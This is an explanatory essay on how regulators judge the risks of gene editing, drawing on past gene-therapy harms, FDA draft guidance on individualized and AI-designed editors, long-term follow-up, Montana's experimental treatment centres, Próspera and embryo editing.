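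A patient who receives a gene editor is exposed to the delivery particle, the editor and the edit for different lengths of time. The delivery particle, often a fatty bubble called a lipid nanoparticle, is mostly gone within days or weeks. The editor lasts for days if it arrives as RNA, but perhaps for years if a virus carries its gene. The edit lasts as long as the cell and its descendants, which can be the rest of the patient's life.

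Suppose a treatment would give 20 of every 100 patients cancer over five years, at a steady rate. Doctors treat 100 people on the same day and discover the problem after a year, when about four are ill. If the treatment is a pill and the risk ends when patients stop taking it, the total stays at about four. If it is a gene edit that cannot be undone, about 16 more people will fall ill even if nobody else is treated.

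The first dose is also harder to choose. Patients usually develop antibodies to the virus that carries the gene, and these can block a second dose, so someone whose first dose is too low may lose their only chance of treatment. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), draft guidance on therapies for very few patients, therefore recommends starting at a dose expected to work based on laboratory data, rather than at a lower dose as in trials with healthy volunteers. Because researchers can't protect the first patients with a tiny dose, they have to rely more on treating few patients and waiting between one patient and the next.

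### Four treatments that harmed patients

| Treatment | Harm | When it appeared | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus for OTC deficiency, 1999 | Immune reaction and organ failure | Within a day | 1 death among 18 treated |
| Gene added by a virus for SCID-X1, from 1999 | Leukaemia | 2 to 15 years | 6 of 20 |
| Elevidys, for muscular dystrophy | Liver failure | Usually within 2 months | 2 deaths among about 900 |
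| Nex-z, for amyloidosis | Severe liver injury | About 3 weeks | 1 death among about 450 |

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a liver disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. In September 1999, doctors in a University of Pennsylvania trial infused a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene into the artery that supplied his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

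Seventeen people had received the virus before Gelsinger, and none had died. But FDA investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion, and that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar virus at high doses. If the researchers had followed their own rules, Gelsinger might not have received the virus.

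The harm in the SCID-X1 gene therapy trials took years to appear. Boys with SCID-X1 have no working immune system and usually die in infancy without treatment. Doctors in Paris and London took bone marrow cells from 20 boys, used a virus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. Most of the boys developed working immune systems, but five got leukaemia two to six years after treatment, and one of them died. In most of the leukaemia cases, the virus had inserted itself beside LMO2, a gene that can drive cells to multiply.

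Doctors found the first leukaemia in 2002, and the Paris team stopped treating new patients. Three more of its patients, who already carried the altered cells, later developed leukaemia. In 2017 French doctors described a sixth case, which appeared about 15 years after treatment.

Researchers have since redesigned such viruses to make this kind of accident less likely, but they have not eliminated it. Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal childhood brain disease, uses a newer type of virus. By mid-2025, 10 of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancer. The FDA then restricted the therapy to boys with no suitable bone marrow donor.

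The use of Elevidys widened faster than the evidence for it. It uses a virus to carry a shortened muscle gene into boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2023 the FDA approved it only for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. A year later, after a trial had missed its main goal, the agency extended it to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. These patients are heavier, so they receive more virus, and few had taken part in the trials. In 2025 two treated teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure.

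A third patient died after receiving a different Sarepta product for another muscle disease, delivered in the same viral shell. On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company refused, then paused shipments four days later. The agency also halted trials of the related products and withdrew a designation that would have let Sarepta reuse data on the shell. Before the end of the month, it let shipments resume for patients who could walk. That November it limited the label to these patients, added its strongest warning and required a safety study of about 200 patients. It also let Sarepta test whether an extra drug to suppress the immune system would make treatment safer for patients who could not walk.

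Two deaths in 900 patients is about one in 450. At that rate, a trial of 100 people would have had only a 20% chance of including even one such death, so staggering when its patients were treated would have helped little. It would have helped more to keep the label narrow until more of the older boys had been through a trial.

Intellia's nex-z is a CRISPR treatment that switches off the gene for transthyretin in the liver. Transthyretin is a protein that can clump in the heart and nerves. In October 2025 a man in his eighties went to hospital with severe liver injury 24 days after his infusion, and he died on 5 November. By then the FDA had put both Phase 3 trials on hold. In January 2026 it allowed the smaller trial, in patients with nerve damage, to resume with closer monitoring of the liver.

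Patients with this disease can also take patisiran or vutrisiran, which lower transthyretin but wear off over weeks or months. Trials of these drugs had already shown that lowering the protein helps patients, so Intellia did not have to test that with a permanent edit. A company whose AI has picked a new target should, where it can, block the target with something reversible before editing it.

### A treatment made for one baby

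KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which, like Gelsinger's disease, lets ammonia build up. The deficiency affects about one baby in 1.3 million, and about half of those with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia and their partners designed a base editor, an enzyme that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, to correct one of his two mutations. They tested the editor in human cells, in mice carrying the mutation and in monkeys.

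KJ received his first dose in February 2025, about six months after the work began. The FDA had taken a week to give permission. Because lipid nanoparticles provoke fewer lasting antibodies than viruses, his doctors could start with a low dose and give two more. He could then eat more protein with less medication, and he went home that June.

A normal trial of KJ's treatment would have been impossible, because nobody could find enough babies with his mutation. Waiting would also have been dangerous, because each rise in ammonia could damage his brain. KJ's doctors took a larger scientific risk than Gelsinger's did, but they had a much better reason. Gelsinger was a fairly healthy teenager, and his doctors exposed him to a serious risk in a trial that could not cure him.

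### The plausible mechanism framework

The FDA wants to turn cases like KJ's into something a company can get approved. Its framework has five conditions:

| Condition | KJ's case | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A specific abnormality clearly causes the disease | Both his copies of one gene were faulty | Doctors often don't know whether a rare mutation is harmful |
| The therapy acts on that abnormality or close to it | The editor corrected one of the two copies | Some damage happens before birth |
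| The course of the untreated disease is well known | Severe cases are often fatal in infancy | Very rare diseases have few past patients |
| Tests confirm that the therapy hit its target | His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky and inferred the edit from his improvement | Surgeons can't safely sample many organs |
| Patients improve | He ate more protein with less medication | The disease may vary by itself |

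Under the framework, the company must still meet the legal standard of substantial evidence, which the FDA expects to come from a single trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as proof of editing. The first-in-human trial may also be the pivotal one. The company must explain why it can't run a randomised trial, and should start recording each patient's pre-treatment condition while the therapy is still in the laboratory. Approval can be ordinary or accelerated, depending on what the trial measures.

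The third and fifth conditions substitute for a control group. Suppose all three patients in a trial improve. If one in ten patients would improve as much without treatment, this result would occur by chance only once in 1,000 trials. If four in ten would, it would occur by chance about once in 16, and the trial would prove very little. The FDA is willing to rely on a before-and-after comparison when the effect is dramatic, quick and unlikely to have happened without treatment. For slower diseases, it wants detailed records of untreated patients, longer follow-up or a suitable marker.

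The SCGE Consortium (2026), a group of researchers who develop genome editing, calls the requirement for a "well-characterized" natural history vague. It asks for flexibility because many of its members work on diseases with very few known patients. Flexibility is fair when the therapy's effect is large. But if the natural history records are poor and the effect is small, nobody can tell whether the therapy works, and a more flexible standard would only hide that uncertainty.

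Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist, and Steven Joffe, a physician and bioethicist, fear that extending the FDA's plausible mechanism framework to common diseases would lower the agency's standards. In their comment to the agency, published as Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they support approving therapies for one patient or a handful, but want the final guidance to limit the framework to those cases. The draft says a company should show that the mutation is unique to its patients, while FDA leaders have said publicly that the framework could cover common diseases too. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also ask for changes on manufacturing, the scope of approvals and what companies must do after approval. They had earlier objected that the FDA announced the policy in a journal article before opening it to comment.

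The reason to accept a trial without a control group is that a randomised trial can't be done. That reason doesn't apply to common diseases, where a randomised trial is possible and a plausible mechanism is no substitute for one.

The framework is weaker on safety. If five patients receive a therapy and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45%. The FDA accepts that it will know little about safety at approval, and it will probably require more data later. Accepting this uncertainty was sensible for KJ, but it is less attractive for a patient who could live for decades on existing treatment.

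### One licence for many versions

On 27 October 2026 the FDA published *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, a draft on how to license a family of related edits. Comments closed a month later. Until now, each version of an edit, for each mutation, could have needed its own application and trial. An FDA official called that "infeasible" and "not necessary" in a webinar, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026).

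The draft would let a company define an "individualized feature space", a set of boundaries within which the treatment may vary. The company might propose a range of guide sequences, and perhaps several editor proteins, while keeping the delivery particle, its formulation and the strength fixed. Every version must treat the same single-gene disease and aim for the same result, such as restoring the gene's normal sequence. The process would run roughly like this:

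1. The company tests several versions in patients, chosen to represent the whole range it wants to cover.
2. It applies for one licence, with laboratory standards that each later version must meet.
3. It agrees with the FDA in advance how it will test and report new versions.
4. After approval, it adds a version inside the boundaries on laboratory evidence, as a manufacturing change, without a new trial.
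5. If it wants wider boundaries, it needs the FDA's approval first. A fundamental change or a significant new risk may require a new application.

MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a trade association summary, notes that the company must still check each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. The draft also leaves open how to design the original trial and how to show that laboratory results predict outcomes in patients.

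That last gap matters most because a laboratory test can measure how often an editor corrects a mutation in cultured cells, but patients' livers may respond differently. As with first doses, companies could publish their forecasts before treating anyone. If the forecasts were wrong for part of the range, the FDA could narrow the boundaries there.

Beam Therapeutics expects each new version to need only about 10% of a full development programme, according to Nexithon Technologies, though no company has yet put a version through the process. Beam has chosen three base editors for phenylketonuria (PKU), a disease in which a common amino acid builds up and damages the brain. It believes they could suit up to half of American patients and plans to start dosing in early 2027. This is already a very different use of the idea from KJ's case, because thousands of Americans have PKU and most manage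 it with diet or drugs.

### When safety data carry over

In June 2026 the agency gave its most detailed account of what a company may reuse, in FDA's *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), also a draft. The principle is that data about one part of a treatment carry over if that part stays the same and the parts that change don't affect it:

| Evidence from the earlier product | May carry over if | Needs new tests if |
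|---|---|---|
| Where the particles go in the body | The particles have the same lipids, size and charge, or the virus has a similar shell | New contents alter the particles, or the shell changes |
| General toxicity of the delivery system | The particles go to the same places at similar doses | The dose, route or manufacturing differs much |
| Whether the lipids damage DNA | The lipids are identical in type and proportion | The company adds a new ingredient or impurity |
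| How well the edit works | Only as general support for the approach | The guide, the editor or the target site changes |
| Unintended edits elsewhere | The guide, editor and cell type are all identical | The guide changes |
| Damage to chromosomes | The guide, editor and cell type are all identical | The edit is in a new place, or the patient's cells repair DNA poorly |

A company can use the same sequencing technique and software for every version of a therapy, but it has to run them again for each guide RNA, because results carry over less easily than methods.

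A little arithmetic shows why. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion positions on each of its two strands, and a guide matches 20 letters. By chance alone, an exact second match for a given guide is very unlikely. But an editor sometimes acts on a site that differs from the guide by a few letters, and there are 32,551 sequences within three letters of any 20-letter guide. The most common CRISPR enzyme also needs two particular letters next to the site, which one position in 16 has. So the expected number of near matches is

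2 × 3.1 billion × 32,551 ÷ 4²⁰ ÷ 16 ≈ 11.

Real DNA isn't random, so some guides have far more near matches than they would by chance, and some have fewer. Most of these sites are never edited, or editing them does no harm. But each new guide has its own list of sites, so a clean result for an old guide doesn't show whether the new one's sites are safe. The list also differs slightly between patients, because a person's genetic variants can create a match that most people lack. FDA's *Safety Assessment of Genome Editing in Human Gene Therapy Products*, an April 2026 draft on sequencing methods, covers these sites as well. Companies mostly endorsed the draft but asked what they must recheck after changing how they make a product, according to RAPS's *Industry wants more clarity on NGS for assessing gene therapy safety*.

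Clinical results divide in the same way. Suppose a company has treated 60 people with ten versions of a therapy, six people per version, and has seen no serious harm. All 60 patients provide evidence about a harm caused by the shared particle, so its true rate is probably below 5%. If a harm comes from one particular guide, only the six patients who received that guide are informative, and the rate could be as high as 39%.

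If every patient receives a different guide, researchers cannot measure the risk of any single guide, but they can measure how often the whole process, including laboratory screening, lets a harmful one through. If 60 patients each received a different guide and none were harmed, that would suggest that fewer than 5% of future patients will be harmed, as long as the company designs future guides in the same way and screens them as strictly. This is the best available evidence for such a product line.

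Evidence of harm should carry over between products on the same terms as evidence of safety. The death in Sarepta's other trial counted as a warning about Elevidys because the two products shared a shell, and the FDA was right to halt the related trials together. Companies have asked the agency to extend the June draft to other cell and gene therapies, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance*. If the agency agrees, it should require any company that reuses safety data to report serious harms across every product that shares the part, and to say in advance which harms would pause them all.

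### When AI redesigns the editor or the shell

OpenCRISPR-1 is an editing enzyme that the company Profluent designed with a language model trained on natural CRISPR proteins. It differs by about 400 amino acids from SpCas9, the bacterial enzyme in most CRISPR treatments. In tests on human cells, it edited the intended sites about as often as SpCas9 did (a median of 56%, compared with 48%) and edited a set of unintended sites much less often (0.3%, compared with 6%). Profluent released it in 2024 for others to use.

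It works with the same guides as SpCas9, which makes it a useful test of the June draft. If two editors use an identical guide and need the same neighbouring letters, a company may reuse the computer-generated list of risky sites. It must then check those sites with the new editor, and may have to look for errors that only the new editor makes. If researchers test a new enzyme only where the old one is known to err, the new one will tend to look safer than it is.

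A redesign that changes which neighbouring letters the enzyme needs would make more of the old evidence useless. Designers want an enzyme that needs only one particular letter because it could reach more mutations. But the expected number of near matches in the calculation above would rise from about 11 to about 46, and even the old list would be incomplete.

Changing the editor therefore affects every version at once. The company keeps most of its data on the particle, but has to repeat the editing and safety tests for each guide and watch for immune reactions to an unfamiliar protein. Every product that uses the enzyme would also share any fault in it, and this kind of shared error justifies a common limit. So the FDA should be reluctant to let a company place a newly designed editor inside existing boundaries on laboratory data alone. It should be equally cautious about a natural enzyme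 that has never been used in a patient.

A new viral shell changes even more, because the shell largely determines which organs the virus enters and how the immune system responds. In 2021, researchers at Harvard and Google used machine learning to design changes to one small region of a common shell. About 110,000 of the roughly 200,000 designs could still assemble and carry DNA, but each might enter different organs from the original. Data on where the original shell went, including whether it reached the ovaries or testes, would therefore no longer apply.

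AI could also make a shell safer. If a redesigned shell entered muscle more efficiently, doctors could give less of it, and the liver would probably receive a smaller dose. The company should have to show this in animals and then in a few patients, because shells that avoid the liver end up elsewhere in the body.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

The FDA's 2020 guidance recommends following patients for up to 15 years after genome editing, or after treatment with a virus that inserts itself into DNA. It recommends up to five years for the common viruses that mostly don't insert themselves, including the type used in Elevidys. Doctors should examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire may be enough. The agency wants companies to look for abnormal cell growth, immune reactions and tumours as well as unintended edits, according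 to CGTLive's *Proposed FDA Gene Editing Guidance Emphasizes Long-Term Safety Evaluations*, which covered an earlier draft.

Fifteen years of follow-up would have been just about long enough to detect the sixth leukaemia in the SCID-X1 trials, but it is a short time in the life of someone treated as a baby. Many patients will also drop out. If 5% are lost each year, only 46% will remain after 15 years, and those who die may be among the hardest to trace.

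Small companies often close or drop a product well before then. It would be safest for each company to pay into a fund at the time of treatment and for a public registry to hold the records, including the exact guide, editor and shell each patient received. Doctors could then trace everyone who received the same faulty part and test their blood more often. They could not remove the edit, but some cancers are easier to treat when found early.

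The FDA says it is open to reducing the length or frequency of follow-up as safety data accumulate. That makes sense for a familiar particle whose harms appear within weeks, but it would be premature for a new gene editor, because five years without apparent harm would not have ruled out the leukaemias that appeared later.

### How many patients, and how fast

A limit on each version would be pointless if every patient has a different one. Regulators should count patients by the parts they share. The wait between patients should then depend on which part is new:

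| What is new | Pace for the first patients | When to widen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the guide | No extra wait once its laboratory tests are complete | Already allowed within the licence |
| The editor | One at a time, about two months apart | After several patients, if results match the laboratory forecasts |
| The particle or viral shell | One at a time, about two months apart, with frequent liver tests | After several patients, including some of the heaviest or frailest |
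| The disease, if it is common or has other treatments | A cap on the total across all versions | After the first group has passed the likely latency of cancer |

Waiting two months after each patient before treating the next is long enough to reveal most liver injuries like those after Elevidys and nex-z. At that pace, reaching the sixth patient takes ten months. A baby like KJ can't wait that long, so doctors should be able to treat a patient early if the disease is likely to kill or disable them before their turn.

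Cancer caused by a gene editor takes years to appear, so a cap on how many people are treated in the meantime limits the harm. Suppose a new editor gives 5% of patients cancer after three years, and a company could treat 200 people a year. Without a cap, 600 people will have received it by the time the first cases appear, and about 30 of them will get cancer. Capping treatment at 50 people until then would reduce that to two or three, and there would still be a 92% chance of at least one case that reveals the problem. The right cap depends almost entirely on what patients lose by waiting.

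The cap makes 550 people wait. If they have PKU and can manage it with diet or drugs, most would go without the benefits of the edit for a while but could have it later. If they have a disease that would kill half of them within the three years without the edit, the cap would cause about 275 deaths to prevent about 27 cancers. A product line for fatal diseases of infancy should therefore grow as fast as doctors can treat and follow the patients, while one for PKU should start with a few dozen people, even if both use the same editor.

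## Enhancements for healthy people

The usual phases of testing are designed for treatments, whose risks can be weighed against the harm a disease does. Someone with PKU, for example, can compare the risks of a gene edit with the harm of the disease. A healthy person who wants stronger muscles, a better memory or a longer life can't make that comparison.

The FDA can approve a product that treats no disease. In 2002 it approved Botox for frown lines after trials in 537 people. Those trials were fairly easy to run because doctors could see the result within a month and the effect wore off within about four months. Many enhancements would be harder to test. If a drug raised memory scores by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), researchers would need about 4,200 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were five times as large,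 they would need about 170. A drug that slows ageing might take decades to show a benefit. Demand could also be very large, since almost anyone might want an enhancement.

### How much risk healthy people should face

Preventive vaccines are the best existing standard, because the people who receive them are mostly healthy. Their trials are far larger than those of drugs for severe diseases. The last column applies the rule of three, assuming that half the participants received the product, or all of them in Skysona's case:

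| Product | Recipients | People in trials | A harm could go unseen if it affects fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine | Healthy infants | About 70,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine | Mostly healthy adults | About 43,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Average drug in Phase 3 | Patients | 630 | 1 in 100 |
| Skysona, a gene therapy | Boys with a fatal brain disease | 67 | 1 in 22 |

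RotaTeq's trials were so large because of the bowel obstructions that RotaShield had caused.

Suppose a drug kills one person in 10,000. If it cuts the death rate among patients with a disease from 20% to 15%, it saves 500 of every 10,000 patients and kills one. If ten million healthy people take an enhancement with the same risk, it kills 1,000 and may not save anyone.

Those deaths don't automatically rule the product out. For a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death shortens life by about a day and a half on average. An enhancement that reliably added a month of healthy life would give users far more time than it took away. But the company would have to prove that it added the month, and until then users would be risking death for an unproven benefit.

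Researchers would also struggle to prove that the risk was low enough. About 30,000 people would have to take the product without a death from it before researchers could say that the fatal risk was probably below 1 in 10,000. About 60 of 30,000 people aged 40 die within a year anyway, so nobody would notice three extra deaths from a common cause such as heart attacks. A very large trial with a control group could narrow the uncertainty, but some of the remaining risk would become clear only as more people used the product.

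### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Montana lets people buy treatments long before anyone has run trials that large. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created licensed centres to sell treatments that have completed Phase 1 but lack FDA approval. The treatment must either still be in an FDA-approved trial or have a documented safety record from a qualified medical institution. Buyers need a health care provider's recommendation and must give informed consent, but they don't have to be ill. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), which contains the final rules, changed an "and" to an "or" so that a patient's file can list desired health outcomes instead of a diagnosis.

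The lawyer Kyle Faget points out in McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana’s post-Phase I drug access law* (2026) that Montana lets manufacturers sell experimental drugs to patients outside trials at a profit, while federal programmes let them recover only their direct costs.

Under the rules, which took effect in July 2026, a review board must approve each treatment. The board needs at least five members, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data, and none of them may have a financial interest in the centre. Infinita, an organisation founded by the investor Niklas Anzinger, set up the first board, which charges $12,500 per submission, according to *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported that the first drug had received approval by early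 September. The first clinic was expected to open around the end of the year, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*.

Centres must report serious harms to the state within five days. The law firm Duane Morris considered this stricter than the FDA's own rules for access outside trials in *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026). It also questioned whether boards that centres share or hire would be consistently rigorous. Each board must publish a yearly summary of harms and results, and centres must keep patient files for five years after discharge.

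But the state does not require a control group. The yearly summaries might therefore reveal an unusual illness but not a modest rise in heart attacks, and they will rarely show whether a treatment works. The department also declined to require review by an institutional review board, because it says the centres do not run trials. The last leukaemia in the SCID-X1 trials appeared 15 years after treatment, and a centre could have discarded its records long before a cancer like that appeared.

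Consent is also a problem. Even if all 51 people in an average Phase 1 trial took the drug, the trial could miss a harm that affects one person in 17. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, about four in five drugs that pass Phase 1 are never approved. Montana's consent form must describe the most likely outcome, so for a typical drug it should say that the drug probably won't provide the hoped-for benefit. "This could endanger patients," the law professor Sharona Hoffman said in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman discusses Montana passing bill* (2025).

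### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, a privately run business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, relies on insurance instead of a drug regulator. Companies must pass background checks and carry liability insurance, according to Frazee, who wrote a guide to the zone's health rules. They can choose which regulations to follow, but Próspera warns that companies that choose only its common law may owe three times the damages if they wrongfully injure someone.

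This system gives companies a reason to avoid injuries that appear quickly and have an obvious cause. It works less well for a cancer that appears ten years later, when the patient may be unable to prove the cause and the company may have closed. The zone's future is uncertain because Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional.

The American company Minicircle tested a gene therapy there that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The therapy uses a plasmid, a ring of DNA whose effects are meant to wear off. MedPath's *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans* lists 43 participants, no control group and outcomes measured over three months. Volunteers had to show "openness to morphological change" and could report harms through an online form. Even if none of the 43 suffered a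 particular harm, its true rate could be about 1 in 15. Without a control group, the trial couldn't separate the therapy's effect from the effect of extra exercise.

Fortune (2023) reported that the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson received the therapy in September 2023 and called himself "a genetically enhanced human". Johnson cited a 30% increase in mouse lifespan, but nobody had shown a similar benefit in healthy people.

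Another company, Unlimited Bio, sells a gene therapy that adds VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. Russia approved the therapy in 2011 for patients with poor circulation in their legs. In February 2025, two of the company's staff became the first healthy people to receive it, according to Unlimited Bio (2025). Its use in patients is some evidence of safety, but healthy people have less to gain and more years in which a late harm could appear. The cancer drug Avastin works by blocking VEGF, so researchers should check whether adding VEGF helps undetected tumours grow.

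Unlimited Bio's next trial carries more risk. According to Clinical Trials Finder, 12 participants aged 45 to 75 will receive a follistatin gene carried by a virus, and some will also receive the VEGF therapy. They will take rapamycin for about two months to limit their immune response to the virus, according to Veeva. Because a virus delivers the gene, any harm might continue after the trial is stopped. The company's chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that he doubted American or European regulators would approve these therapies based on human data from Próspera. The volunteers may therefore take the risk without helping to get a therapy approved.

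### Embryo editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already wash sperm to prevent infection, so the edit was closer to an enhancement than a treatment. One twin kept an unedited copy of the gene and probably gained little protection. A third edited child was born later, and outside scientists have not been able to examine any of the three. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

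By late 2025, at least three American start-ups were working toward editing human embryos: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. Since 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials of heritable edits. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries banned pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly allowed them. As a result, there is no accepted standard for what a company must show before a first pregnancy, and no system for following the children.

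Editing embryos poses serious safety problems. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University used CRISPR to cut a gene in human embryos. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and many cells then lost part or all of a chromosome. Base editors like the one KJ received may avoid much of this damage but can still make unintended changes. Even if ten edited children all reached age 40 without a particular illness, the edit could cause that illness in one person in four. By then, some would have passed the edit to their own children.

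### What AI has contributed

AI has played little part in the enhancements people can buy today, such as those based on follistatin and VEGF, which are natural human proteins. The most notable AI work so far concerns the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. The process usually takes weeks and works in fewer than one cell in 1,000.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, announced that a specialised language model had redesigned two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4. Many of the new proteins differed from the natural versions by more than 100 amino acids. In laboratory tests on human cells, the best ones raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. Treated cells also showed less DNA damage.

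OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) calls the body "programmable", but a stronger reprogramming protein is not necessarily better inside a person. Although researchers want cells in a laboratory dish to turn completely into stem cells, such cells can form tumours in the body, as they did in 2013 when Spanish researchers switched on the four natural factors in mice. Switching the factors on in short bursts seems safer, and in 2016 it lengthened the lives of mice with a disease that causes rapid ageing.

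The natural factors are closer to human use. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences to test three of them in patients with optic nerve diseases. Doctors can turn the genes on and off with an antibiotic. The redesigned proteins would still need animal studies and a first-in-human trial. On the average timeline, their approval for any disease would be about ten years away, and evidence that the proteins help healthy people would take longer. In Montana, however, a company could ask to sell them to healthy people after Phase 1.

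### The case for letting adults choose

People already accept serious risks for reasons other than treating their own illness. About one in 10,000 living kidney donors dies from the operation, and surgeons let healthy adults take that risk if they understand it. A donor saves someone else, but adults may also climb dangerous mountains purely for themselves. It is hard to explain why they should be free to do that but not to try a drug that might keep them healthy for longer.

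Early volunteers can also protect later users. If 300 volunteers reveal a harm that affects one person in 100, and ten million people who would have used the product avoid it, the volunteers have prevented about 100,000 injuries.

Some people will buy enhancements whether or not American law allows it. Dylan Livingston, who runs a group that lobbied for Montana's law, said a millionaire would be better off getting an experimental gene therapy in Montana than in Honduras, according to Gizmodo. Matt Kaeberlein, an ageing researcher on Montana's first review board, sees the law as a "middle ground" between slow trials and unregulated clinics. His description seems fair when Montana is compared with Próspera, in Honduras.

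### The case for limits

An optional enhancement can become hard to refuse once other people take it. Students, soldiers and athletes might take one mainly to keep up. If ten million students took a drug that improved all their exam results equally, nobody's rank would change, but 1,000 of them would die if the drug carried the fatal risk in the earlier example. This objection is weaker for an enhancement such as protection from disease, which is valuable even if everyone has it.

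Future children cannot consent to having their genes edited. Parents make many risky decisions for their children, and a few couples can have a healthy genetically related child only by editing an embryo. But for most inherited diseases, parents can test embryos and choose a healthy one. An edit meant to make a healthy child taller or cleverer would impose a permanent risk for a benefit the child might not want.

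Early sales can also keep researchers from gathering the evidence people need to make informed choices. As with accelerated approval, people who can already get a product are reluctant to join a trial of it. Science-Based Medicine argues that right-to-try laws were always partly a way to weaken the FDA. Whatever the laws' backers intended, early volunteers help later users only if someone records what happens and compares it with what would have happened anyway.

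### Rules that both sides could accept

A lottery would resolve much of this conflict. Suppose 6,000 adults want an enhancement and a regulator lets 3,000 have it in the first year. If the company chooses those 3,000 at random, the rest become a control group and can have the product a year later if it seems safe. The comparison would be weak for outcomes such as mood, because people would know whether they had received the product. It would be much better for deaths, hospital admissions and blood tests.

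| Rule | Why defenders of choice could accept it | Why critics could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Places go by lottery while numbers are limited | Applicants wait but are not refused for being healthy | It creates a fair control group |
| The limit rises from 300 people to 3,000 and then 30,000, after each group has passed the likely latency of harm | Later buyers know more about what they are choosing | Fewer people suffer an unexpected harm |
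| Companies pay in advance for long follow-up and publish all results | It costs money but doesn't stop anyone from choosing | Late harms are more likely to come to light |
| Companies test a temporary version before a permanent one, where possible | Users can change their minds | Stopping treatment can limit the harm |

The two sides would still disagree about whether a company must prove a benefit before unlimited sale. A reasonable compromise would depend on how long the effects last. Adults could buy a short-acting product without that proof if its safety record had passed all three limits and the label clearly stated that nobody knew whether it worked. For a permanent product, the company should first have to prove a benefit in a randomised trial, because a disappointed buyer can't reverse the effects.

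Embryo editing needs a stricter rule. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies recommended limiting any first uses to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected, genetically related child. Some defenders of choice could accept that limit as a first step, but many critics would still oppose it. Doctors would have to follow the children into adulthood, though the children would be free to drop out. Nobody should edit embryos for enhancement until that first group has grown up, which will take at least several decades.
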